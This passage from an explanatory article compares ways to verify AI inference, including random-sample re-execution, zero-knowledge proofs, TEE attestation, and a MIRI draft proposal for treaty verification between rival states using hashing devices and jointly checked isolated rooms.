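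Checking a random sample makes both methods cheaper. The operator first commits to a record of all its answers, and the verifier then chooses which ones to check. If each answer has a probability p of being chosen and the operator has falsified m of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^m

Re-executing one answer in 1,000 adds about 0.1% to the computation. This has a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 3,000 answers, but only a 0.1% chance of catching one who falsifies a single answer. Sampling therefore suits a regulator looking for sustained cheating better than a patient who depends on one answer. Sampling also works with proofs. If proving an answer takes 1,000 times as much computation as producing it, proving one answer in 100,000 would add about 1%.

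Neither method keeps the hospital's records secret from the cloud operator, because the operator runs the model on readable data. A customer who needs this secrecy still needs a TEE or a way to compute on encrypted data, which Gloria Z describes as less practical for now.

### Verification without a mutually trusted chip

Cankaya's proposal is for rival states that won't accept each other's chips. He points out that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. His design lets each side trust only its own hardware:

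1. Simple devices on the network cables hash all the traffic that enters and leaves the AI servers. The inspecting side receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
2. The inspecting side later picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The owner enters the matching data into an isolated room in its own facility, which contains one set of computers trusted by the owner and another trusted by the inspecting side.
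4. Each set checks the data against the hashes, runs the recorded work again and judges whether the agreement allowed it.
5. A short result leaves the room only if both sets agree.

The inspecting side's computers must confirm every result, so the owner can't fake a pass. The inspecting side can't smuggle out secrets in its hashes or results, because the owner receives a copy of everything the inspecting side's devices send and recomputes it. Glass fibre splitters, which both sides can inspect under a microscope, make these copies. The design also needs guards, cameras and inspections to ensure no cable bypasses the devices.

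| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Cost | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation | The chip maker, the firmware and everyone with access to the machine | 1.0% to 7.5% less throughput in NVIDIA's test | Tested with 397 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptographic assumptions and the proof checker | Several orders of magnitude slower for each proved answer | Small models, if every answer needs a proof |
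| Re-execution | Its own hardware, and the operator's record of what ran | About one extra run for each checked answer | Any model that its hardware can run |
| MIRI's proposal | Its own hardware, the inspected optical parts and the guards | Target below 10%, ideally below 1% | Intended for large AI data centres |

The cost of MIRI's proposal is a design target rather than a measurement. Cankaya published the draft to invite criticism, and leaves several problems open. One is how to interpret a failed check, which could mean cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. If the inspecting side treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, cheating carries little risk. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate failed checks.

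The proposal also brings a learned component back into the trusted base. Re-running the work can show that a permitted model produced the recorded answer, but someone still has to judge whether the use was forbidden, for example whether a conversation was part of a fraud. Millions of pieces of work would need screening each day, and Cankaya suggests using AI agents as inspectors. If both sides run the same inspector model, they will share its mistakes and may reach the same wrong verdict, but different models may give different verdicts on borderline cases, and each mismatch would start an investigation.
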